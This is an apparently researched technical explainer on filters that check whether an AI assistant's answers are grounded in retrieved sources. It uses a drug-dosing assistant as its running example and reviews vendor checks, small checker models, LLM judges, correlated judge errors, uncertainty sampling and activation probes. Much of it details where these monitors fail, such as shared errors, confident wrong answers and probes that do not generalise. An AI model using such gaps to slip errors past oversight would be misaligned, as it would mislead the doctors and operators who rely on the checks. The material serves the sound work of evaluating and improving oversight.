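The service has two tiers, and the default, Classic, is the stricter one. It lowers the grounding score for any information that the source does not state, which AWS says includes reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. This would lower the score of the correct answer "10 mg twice a day", which a simple number rule would also stop, and a high threshold might block it. An answer that copies a sentence about the wrong group of patients adds nothing to the source, so this rule gives no reason to lower its score.

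The Standard tier accepts answers that include reasoning, and AWS says its scores vary less when the same meaning is worded differently. It should therefore block fewer good answers. But the checker must now judge which inferences are sound, and a plausible wrong inference may be more likely to pass. AWS gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for either tier in the manual. It suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for reasoning and conversation on Standard, and tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data if they change tiers. Standard also requires customers to let AWS process requests in more than one region, which a hospital may not be able to accept.

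Microsoft's equivalent is an entailment model. Microsoft said in its 2024 announcement that it had fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on examples of the task) to classify claims as entailed by the source, refuted by it or neutral. The operator chooses between settings for summaries and for question answering. In Microsoft's examples, only the question-answering request includes the user's question, so the choice could determine whether the third dosing answer passes. The operator can also choose a medical setting, and either a fast mode that returns only a verdict or a slower mode that also explains it. Microsoft supports the check only in English.

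### How accurate small checkers are

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is often quoted for its finding that the best checkers of the time performed close to chance. Twelve checkers scored between 44.9% and 57.7% on balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good answers that pass. Guessing would score 50%.

The figure depends heavily on how Bao and colleagues chose the cases. They wanted their annotators to spend their time on difficult summaries, so they ran five checkers on summaries by ten language models. They kept the source passages with the most disagreement, requiring the checkers to disagree on at least seven of a passage's ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 660 summaries.

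When five checkers split three to two on a yes-or-no question, either two or three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that case is either 60% or 40%, however well they do on other cases. All five were among the twelve checkers that Bao and colleagues then scored. The five checkers' low result is therefore largely due to how the cases were selected. Bao and colleagues also warn that their rankings do not hold for all summaries.

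The cases are hard even for three checkers from the MiniCheck family that were not used to select them, which scored only 50.5% to 55.0%. Human annotators also found the cases difficult, and their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. But the errors are detectable, since language models given labelled examples scored up to 84.0% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

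A year after *FaithBench*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. An encoder is a model that reads and classifies text but does not write it. RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), got 90.2% of cases right on one set of questions and 88.5% on another, while GPT-4o got 95.5% and 98.1%. The encoder made about six times as many errors as GPT-4o on the second set, so "rival" overstates that result, but it needed only a fraction of the computation of even an 8-billion-parameter language model.

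Abbes and colleagues' checker tests whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question, before any model has written an answer. It would give the same score to the first four dosing answers, because they share the same question and passage. It can prevent a system from trying to answer when the passage doesn't contain enough information, but it is not an output filter.

Parchiev and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same checkers. The table gives AUROCs for finding unsupported answers (first three columns) and for deciding whether the passage can answer the question (last column).

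| Checker | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | SQuAD 2.0, answers | SQuAD 2.0, answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large (encoder), fine-tuned | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.737 | 0.500 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (encoder), fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.870 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, not fine-tuned | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.913 |

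DeBERTa, already trained on entailment, ties with GPT-5.4-mini on answerability but falls well behind on all three tests of finished answers, so the favourable finding about encoders does not apply to output filters. After fine-tuning, the somewhat larger Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) beats GPT-5.4-mini in every column. Training on labelled examples from the benchmark gave it an advantage, so it may do less well on an operator's own documents.

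Results on LLM-AggreFact, a broader benchmark, have improved slowly. It combines eleven collections of human-labelled claims, with 29,320 claims in its test set. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) reported an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B. By mid-November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson, the best published average was 79.5%, from a model with 27 billion parameters. Their own three-model system matched that figure. The large general-purpose model in that system scored 79.6% when used alone on a sample of about 3,000 claims, so size alone brought no clear advantage here.

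ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, is the hardest of the eleven collections. None of the six leading systems scores above 61% on it. Si and colleagues report about 80% for GPT-4.1 on a test of the same name, which suggests that they used different labels or a different scoring method. They also report that their 8-billion-parameter checker outperforms GPT-5.2 over twelve tasks.

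Such averages can hide weakness on subtle errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) tested models on fine-grained mistakes, and MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4o. A Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned as a checker reached 93.7%. Like Qwen, this small model did well when its training matched the test.

A checker may be less accurate on an operator's own data than on public test collections. Gerner and colleagues tested the part of their product that combines scores such as groundedness, relevance and completeness, without the part that learns from a client's data. The part they tested correctly classified 94% to 96% of the examples in three public collections, where they had made the wrong answers by altering correct ones. They also tested it on two sets of 100 answers from clients' systems, which the clients had labelled themselves. Its accuracy there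 was 81% for questions about job candidates and 70% for technical support.

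## Using a second language model as the checker

Small checkers learn what counts as support from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can follow written instructions instead, and researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It needs more computation per answer, but the operator can change what it checks for by editing the instructions.

### What the judge receives and returns

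A typical prompt has four parts. For the patient with kidney impairment, it might read as follows (the wording is invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide whether the passages support the answer as a reply to the question. Use only the passages. Quote the line you rely on, explain your reasoning, then write SUPPORTED or UNSUPPORTED. |
| Question | What is the maximum dose for a patient with moderate kidney impairment? |
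| Passages | adults up to 40 mg a day; moderate kidney impairment up to 20 mg; never with drug B |
| Answer | Up to 40 mg |

The judge writes an explanation and a verdict, and the filter acts on the verdict. Some operators ask for a score or a list of unsupported statements instead.

"Up to 40 mg" is the third of the five bad answers. It passes a similarity check and may pass an entailment model that is given the answer without the question. If the operator includes the question in the judge's prompt, the judge also has the patient's condition, and writing an explanation lets it match that condition to the right line of the passage. The judge should therefore catch this answer, although this is a prediction from how the check works, not a test result.

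The wording of the judge's instructions matters more for the patient who takes drug B. The passage supports "up to 20 mg", so a judge asked only to confirm support would probably approve the answer. If the operator also asks whether the answer omits anything in the passages that would change what the doctor should do, the judge is more likely to mention the ban. No such wording helps with the outdated guideline, because the new limit is not in the prompt.

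### How accurate judges are

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper co-written by staff of the software company Vectara, compares judges with small checkers on four collections of human-labelled summaries. The best judge, GPT-4o with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. The best small checker, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, reached 73.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size to MiniCheck, scored only 58.2% as a judge with the same prompt as GPT-4o.

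Splitting the summary into claims raised a small MiniCheck encoder's score from 62.5% to 68.8%, but GPT-4o did worse when it verified a list of claims (73.0%) than when it judged the whole summary. The prompt changed along with the format, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, a model that can follow a whole text would plausibly do worse when claims are separated from the conditions around them.

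Labelled examples helped much more than the choice of prompt. In FaithBench, the collection of hard cases, each article has summaries by ten models. To check one summary, the FaithJudge method gives the judge the other nine, along with human annotations that mark each hallucinated stretch, point to the relevant part of the article, and label the error as unwanted, questionable or benign (true but absent from the article). With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort reached the 84.0% mentioned earlier, compared with a best score of 68.8% without them.

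In the published counts, the judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a catch rate of 81%, and 27 of the 203 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 13%. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. As the researchers added examples, the catch rate rose notably and the false-alarm rate rose slightly.

The gain was smaller on RAGTruth. The table gives balanced accuracy for o3-mini, with and without annotated answers to the same source. The FaithBench row includes the benign and questionable cases, which the 84.0% figure excludes.

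| Task | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth, text from structured records | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |

Question answering, the task closest to what a filter does, gained the least from FaithJudge's examples, which were labelled answers to the same question from the same passages. A leaderboard that runs many models on a fixed set of questions can supply such examples, but a live filter mostly gets questions for which nobody has labelled any answers. With nine labelled answers in the prompt, a judge may also just be recognizing a mistake that another model has already made. An operator who uses examples about other questions should therefore not expect FaithJudge's scores.

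The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model is the judge. When three models judged the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself classified 31 (6%) as hallucinated, o3-mini classified 52 (10%), and Llama 4 Maverick classified 71 (14%).

These judges are now old. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones on a related task, in which the judge receives a long output and decides whether it meets one written requirement. Some outputs are research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and others are logs of coding agents, averaging 49,400. As in a groundedness check, the judge has to find the relevant part of a text and compare it with a statement, but it doesn't compare an answer with its sources. The table gives balanced accuracy.

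| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the individual annotators. This may be partly because Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and an operator's real cases will include such requirements.

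The researchers found two main patterns in the remaining errors. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they added conditions that the requirement did not contain. In the dosing assistant, a judge with the first fault could pass "up to 40 mg" because the drug and the number match the passage. A judge with the second could reject the correct answer "10 mg twice a day" because the passage doesn't use those words.

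The effect of stricter instructions varied by model. On the coding logs, a prompt demanding that requirements be met explicitly and in full raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2, so an operator who changes the judge has to test the prompt again. Checking several requirements in one request saves money, but every model tested was less accurate on the coding logs when given four or five at once, often by 10 points or more. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped up to about three to five votes. More votes changed little, because voting removes random variation but not the errors that the judge makes every time.

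### Whether checking is easier than answering

One argument for using a second model is that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. If the same holds for questions about documents, even a checker no more capable than the assistant should catch many of its errors.

Checking an answer is only partly easier than producing one. The assistant has to search all the passages and compose a reply. If it also quotes the line it used, the judge can easily compare the two. But the quotation only shows that some support exists. To establish that nothing else in the passages limits the answer, the judge has to read all of them and work out which lines apply to this patient. This repeats the assistant's original task, so the judge can make the same mistake.

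In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models check answers to 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o solved every problem, then each model judged solutions by all 15. The judge saw the problem and a worked solution but no answer key. Their "true negative rate" is the catch rate, and their "true positive rate" is one minus the false-alarm rate.

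The false-alarm rate rose on harder problems, meaning those that few of the models could solve, while the catch rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The judges' explanations suggest that they often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. In a set of hard problems, 39.1% of the explanations for rejecting a correct solution contained a mistake of this kind. A filter that relies on such a judge is therefore most likely to withhold good answers from users with the most difficult questions.

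Zhou and colleagues found that the share of errors a checker caught depended on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference is not simply that strong models fail on harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models carried an early mistake through consistently, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

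Switching to a better assistant can therefore leave users with nearly as many errors as before. Suppose an assistant gives 30 wrong answers in 100 and the judge catches 68% of them, so about 10 reach the user. The operator switches to an assistant that gives only 10 wrong answers in 100, but the judge catches just 17% of them, so about 8 reach the user. A catch rate measured on the old assistant's errors would have predicted about 3. The error rates in this example are invented, but the catch rates are those of Qwen2.5-72B.

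Overall, models that solved more problems were also better judges, but a stronger judge helps least where the operator needs it most. On hard problems, judging accuracy barely improved with the judge's ability, and in logical reasoning it fell below chance. When the solutions came from strong models, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference because neither filtered out many errors.

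GPT-4o was the strongest judge in most of these tests, and current models are far better. Zhou and colleagues found the same main trends with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter model, but the catch rate depends on both the judge and the assistant, and both have improved since. Most of these problems also came without passages to consult. Looking up a dose in one short guideline is much easier than competition mathematics, so the figures should not carry over directly. They are more relevant where an answer combines several passages or requires a calculation.

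### When two models make the same mistake

If a judge works by answering the question itself, the filter fails when both models arrive at the same wrong answer. Operators often choose a judge from another developer to avoid this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

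| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong choices were random | 33% | 13% |

The random baseline assumes that models choose each wrong option equally often, which is unlikely, since exam writers include some options because they look right. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from any similarity between the models. The cause makes no difference to a filter, because the judge misses the plausible error either way.

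After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair (calculated from the published regression). Choosing a judge from a different developer therefore removes only part of the agreement, and choosing two very accurate models adds some back.

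An agreement rate of 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of all wrong answers that a judge would pass. Suppose the judge accepts exactly the answers that match its own. If it can correctly answer half of the questions the assistant gets wrong, it passes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the wrong answers. If it can correctly answer only a fifth of those questions, it passes 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

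Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A real judge also sees the assistant's answer and the passages, so it may do better than the simulated judges.

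Some systems use the same model to write and to check. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models agreed with themselves in these two roles. In one test, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solved its own version. The paper also measured how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for medical exam scores. This evidence is weak because it covers only ten models, and within a single model self-agreement did not predict which topics went wrong. But it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as a sign that the answer is right.

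Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much judges' errors overlap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. They checked three language models' verdicts on the 84 items where a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger language models from the same three vendors repeated nearly as many errors.

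Peng and colleagues compared their three leading judges and reached the opposite conclusion, that good judges are not interchangeable. The sets of errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs.

Much of the gap comes from the two groups counting different things. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 30 of them, and on 18 of those they choose the same wrong option. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 18 out of 30 errors, or 60%. But at least one model is wrong on 170 questions, and both are wrong on only 30 of those, so the overlap is 18%. On a yes-or-no task, two judges that are both wrong must give the same verdict, so the first measure would always be 100%.

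If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap in this second way, their figures are still well above chance. Given the judges' accuracy, independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% on research reports and 7% on coding logs. An overlap of 16.1% means that one judge shares around 28% of its errors with another, and an overlap of 20.6% means it shares around 34%.

The two studies also used different tasks. Most of the items behind Rao and Callison-Burch's figures ask for a rating on a scale, such as the quality of an essay, and human raters had disagreed on most of them. A shared "error" on such items may only mean that the judges grade more strictly than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch also started from the errors with the highest confidence, which are probably the most tempting. Peng and colleagues used yes-or-no requirements with carefully checked labels and counted every error. On Rao and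 Callison-Burch's yes-or-no items about health advice, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, which is far below 96% but nearly twice the expected 24.8%.

Checking groundedness is closer to these yes-or-no tasks than to grading essays, so a second model probably shares some of the first model's errors but not all of them. Experiments with votes among several judges are consistent with this. In the FaithJudge tests, a majority vote of three models scored 88.0% on RAGTruth's news summaries, compared with 84.9% for o3-mini alone. On question answering, the vote scored 83.8% and o3-mini alone scored 85.4%.

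None of these measurements gives the catch rate for a particular assistant and judge. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair on cases with known answers. For a filter, that means collecting wrong answers from the assistant in use and counting how many the judge accepts.

### Whether the judge uses the passages

A judge can also go wrong by relying on what it learned in training, even when its instructions forbid this. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the evidence. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or are insufficient, and cites the ones it used. The software then deletes the cited sentences and repeats the question, up to four times. Once the evidence is gone, the correct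 answer is "insufficient".

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept, so a lower figure is better. FEVER contains claims to be checked against Wikipedia, and SciFact contains scientific claims.

| Model | FEVER, after one deletion | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 0% |
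| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 2% |

The figures don't fully support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that such models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Wikipedia articles often repeat a fact, so after one deletion the remaining sentences may still support the verdict, and a model that cites them is using the evidence correctly. This explanation is less likely after four deletions, but by then two of the four models had nearly stopped giving verdicts. Llama and GPT-4o-mini kept giving verdicts on FEVER but gave far fewer on SciFact. This difference suggests that they relied on memory, because a model is more likely to have learned facts about a famous band than the result of a laboratory study. All four models are small or older, so a current judge may behave differently.

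In a filter, the judge's memory does little harm when it agrees with the facts, though the judge may pass a true statement that the passages don't contain, like the one about *Romeo and Juliet*. The risk is greater when a fact has changed. If the guideline had lowered a dose after the judge's training, the judge might reject the new figure or accept the old one. Memory could also help, since a judge that had learned the newer 10 mg limit could object to "up to 20 mg", but not if it was instructed to use only the passages.

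Training can make the problem much worse or nearly remove it. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, on FEVER claims with their evidence, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 96.2%. But the fine-tuned model kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion, since "insufficient" was never the right verdict in its training examples. They then trained another version that also saw each example with the evidence removed and "insufficient" as the right verdict. This version was 95.7% accurate when the evidence was present and kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. However, it was right on only 74.9% of claims about climate change, compared with 84.5% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

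An operator can use the same test without training anything, by taking answers that the judge has correctly passed, deleting the supporting lines from the passages, and running the judge again. If an answer still passes, either the remaining text supports it, which a person can confirm by reading, or the judge isn't relying on the text.

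## Checks that rely on the model's own uncertainty

An operator can measure how consistently the assistant arrives at the same answer. A model that is guessing should spread its probability over several answers and give different ones on repeated attempts. Unlike rules, small checkers and LLM judges, which all compare the answer with a text, this check needs no source, so it might flag a wrong answer even when the retrieved passage supports it.

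### Token probabilities and repeated samples

The simplest measure is the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its answer. A variant subtracts the probability of the second most likely token. Both require almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, although some providers of hosted models don't release them. However, both measures depend on wording. "Up to 20 mg", "20 mg at most" and "no more than 20 mg" start with different tokens, so a model that always gives the same dose could still assign a low probability to each opening.

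Sampling-based checks put the same question to the model several times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, above zero, and compare the answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed in 2023, checks the samples for contradictions. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) implements SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model, and the score is the share of sample pairs that contradict each other.

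Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Suppose the dosing assistant answers the kidney question ten times. Four samples give a limit of 20 mg, three give 40 mg and three give 10 mg. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09. The maximum, for ten different answers, is ln 10 = 2.30. By the contradiction measure, 33 of the 45 pairs (73%) disagree. A filter with any reasonable threshold would flag the answer, even if the assistant sent the doctor the correct 20 mg.

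Now suppose all ten samples give the same wrong dose, 40 mg. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. Ten samples with the right dose would also have an entropy of 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

### Certain and wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for wrong answers that a model gave with high certainty even though it could answer the question correctly. They used general knowledge questions, with no retrieved text, and worked in three steps:

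1. They generated six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five with some randomness. They kept the questions that the model consistently got right, counting only exact matches with the answer key.
2. They asked these questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob only need to pass a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A wrong answer at this stage counted as a hallucination despite knowledge.
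3. They measured certainty in three ways: by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

The researchers classed answers as certain or uncertain using the threshold that made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. A mistake was a hallucination classed as certain or a correct answer classed as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still classed as certain. A filter with this threshold would therefore have caught 60% to 90% of them, but it would also have flagged many correct answers because their certainty was low.

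The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning (the training that turns a base model into an assistant), and Gemma-2-27B. Instruction tuning made the probabilities less informative. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's had 0.9 or more.

Some of these confident errors may be correct answers. In two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print, the "hallucinated" answer is arguably right. One model called the number of species in an area "species richness", which is the standard term, but the answer key has "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 series, but the key has June Lockhart, who played it in the original. Questions with two good answers would inflate the share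 of confident errors. They would also help explain why the same confident errors recurred under both introductions far more often than chance predicts. Simhi and colleagues take that recurrence as evidence that the errors are not noise.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with the same model families and 56 more natural introductions. This time the model had to answer a question correctly six times out of six for it to be included, and 9% to 43% of the resulting hallucinations were above the certainty threshold. Even an instruction to be accurate could trigger an error. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after a request for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

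Semantic entropy was not consistently better than token probability, which takes less compute. On one of the two question sets, 39.6% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations counted as certain under token probability and 20.0% under semantic entropy. For the tuned version, the figures were 28.7% and 31.2%.

With ten of the natural introductions, the base models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. They made confident errors on only about 0.3% to 5% of those questions. The experiments leave out questions on which a model is certain because it learned something false, so they don't measure what share of all wrong answers are confident.

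These models date from 2024, and the closest tests on newer models measure something different. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) has models choose between two candidates and separately tests whether they know the two facts needed for the choice. When a model knew both facts, its choice was still wrong in 2.6% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. Confidence remained high in many settings, but the test did not use the earlier papers' certainty thresholds.

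*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, the models put substantial probability on the correct answer but spread it over several wordings. This share rose with model size. Sampling might catch many of these errors, because some samples should contain the correct answer.

### When every sample reads the same passage

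Retrieval makes agreement harder to interpret. The probability of an answer depends on which context the search returns:

P(answer | question) = sum over contexts of P(answer | question, context) × P(context | question).

If the search almost always returns the same context, only one term of the sum matters. Further samples then show how consistently the model reads that text, but not whether it is the right text. Ten samples that all recommend 20 mg for the kidney patient would agree just as well if the guideline in the prompt were out of date.

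Julka calls this *retrieval-state lock-in*, and the term also covers cases where the search repeatedly returns nothing and the model answers from memory. In one example, the model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, who is associated with a neighbouring temple, and all five samples gave his name.

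To measure how common this is, Julka sampled five answers from GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1 for each question in six collections. One version of the system used ordinary search by embedding similarity. The other searched a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations extracted from the documents, and fell back on ordinary search when the graph returned too little. The table shows the share of wrong answers for which all five samples agreed.

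| Questions | Ordinary search | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical (RealMedQA) | 9% of 11 errors | 8% of 12 |
| Biomedical, yes/no/maybe (PubMedQA) | 84% of 25 | 67% of 27 |
| Combining several Wikipedia passages (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 79% of 61 | 55% of 76 |
| All six collections | 59% of 280 | 42% of 339 |

A check based only on agreement could therefore catch at most 41% of the errors with ordinary search and 58% with the graph. More samples would help only a little. In a separate run with 20 samples, all the samples still agreed in 68% of the errors with ordinary search on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

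Julka acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat an error for reasons unrelated to the search. In a stress test without the fallback search, all 48 unanimous errors on the clinical questions came from searches that found nothing, so a model can repeat itself without any misleading passage. The measured evidence that stable retrieval increases agreement is a weak correlation, which is less convincing than the argument from probability. On one collection, wrong answers varied less when the samples shared more retrieved material, with coefficients between −0.23 and −0.30.

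Julka also tested whether two other checks could catch the unanimous errors: an entailment check against the passages and a measure of how well the graph connected the question to the answer. Between them, they flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors in the knowledge-graph version. But a combined rule, which required an answer to pass both checks and its samples to vary little, accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers. Of these, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. The rule withheld about 90% of the right answers, too many for most uses.

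### Reading the model's activations

Some detectors examine the model's activations while it writes, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and choosing a token. The usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from answers that people have labelled. A probe adds little computation but requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give.

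*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested five such detectors on Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained or tuned them on RAGTruth, then applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.516 |
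| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.485 |

As with the HALO rules, the combined scores for all tasks overstate how well the detectors work. Simply flagging every answer written from structured records scored 0.712. The detectors could easily learn this shortcut, since a probe identified the task perfectly from the activations. On SQuAD, where the shortcut doesn't help, all five detectors scored close to chance.

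In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues had more success with probes. A probe trained with one style of introduction came within five percentage points of its usual performance when tested with another. Probes also handled high-certainty hallucinations better than abstention rules based on sampling or entropy did. Part of those rules' weakness comes from the test itself, which used high-certainty cases. The probes were tested only on new wording around the same kind of question, which is much easier than new data. A hospital that trains a probe on one set of documents should test it again before using it on another.

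### Which errors uncertainty can catch

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, argue that no detector works best everywhere because errors have different causes. They distinguish four:

| Cause | What happens | Check they expect to work best |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has no firm answer | Uncertainty or activations; a source that contains the fact |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Comparison with a source |
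| Distraction | A word in the question triggers the wrong association | Removing words from the question |
| Unstable reasoning | Small changes lead to different answers | Uncertainty or activations |

In the paper's example of distraction, the question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. Given a choice between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model chooses Clapton, although his link to the All-Stars rules him out, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him. The detector removes the most influential phrase, measures how the model's preference changes, and then repeats this with the remaining phrases. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns these changes into a score.

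The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The ScientistQA questions are those for which the model knew the relevant facts.

| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA, general knowledge | GSM8K, school mathematics | DROP, questions about a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| Best activation-based detector | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
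| Removing phrases | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |

The results only partly fit the theory. Uncertainty measures do badly on ScientistQA, where distraction causes 57% of the errors, and SelfCheckGPT does well on mathematics, where unstable reasoning is fairly common. But semantic entropy performs at chance on the same mathematics problems. Both measures also do reasonably well on TriviaQA, although Tong and colleagues attribute 48% of the errors there to wrong knowledge, which uncertainty measures should miss. Tong and colleagues assigned the causes afterwards, using extra questions and repeated answers, so an operator can't use these categories to pick a detector for each new answer.

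SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need no labelled examples, so their AUROCs of about 0.75 on DROP, which of these tests most resembles a retrieval system, are useful. Julka also found that, in the normal runs, variation among the samples was the most consistent indicator of wrong answers. However, these methods require several generations for every question, while an entailment check requires one.

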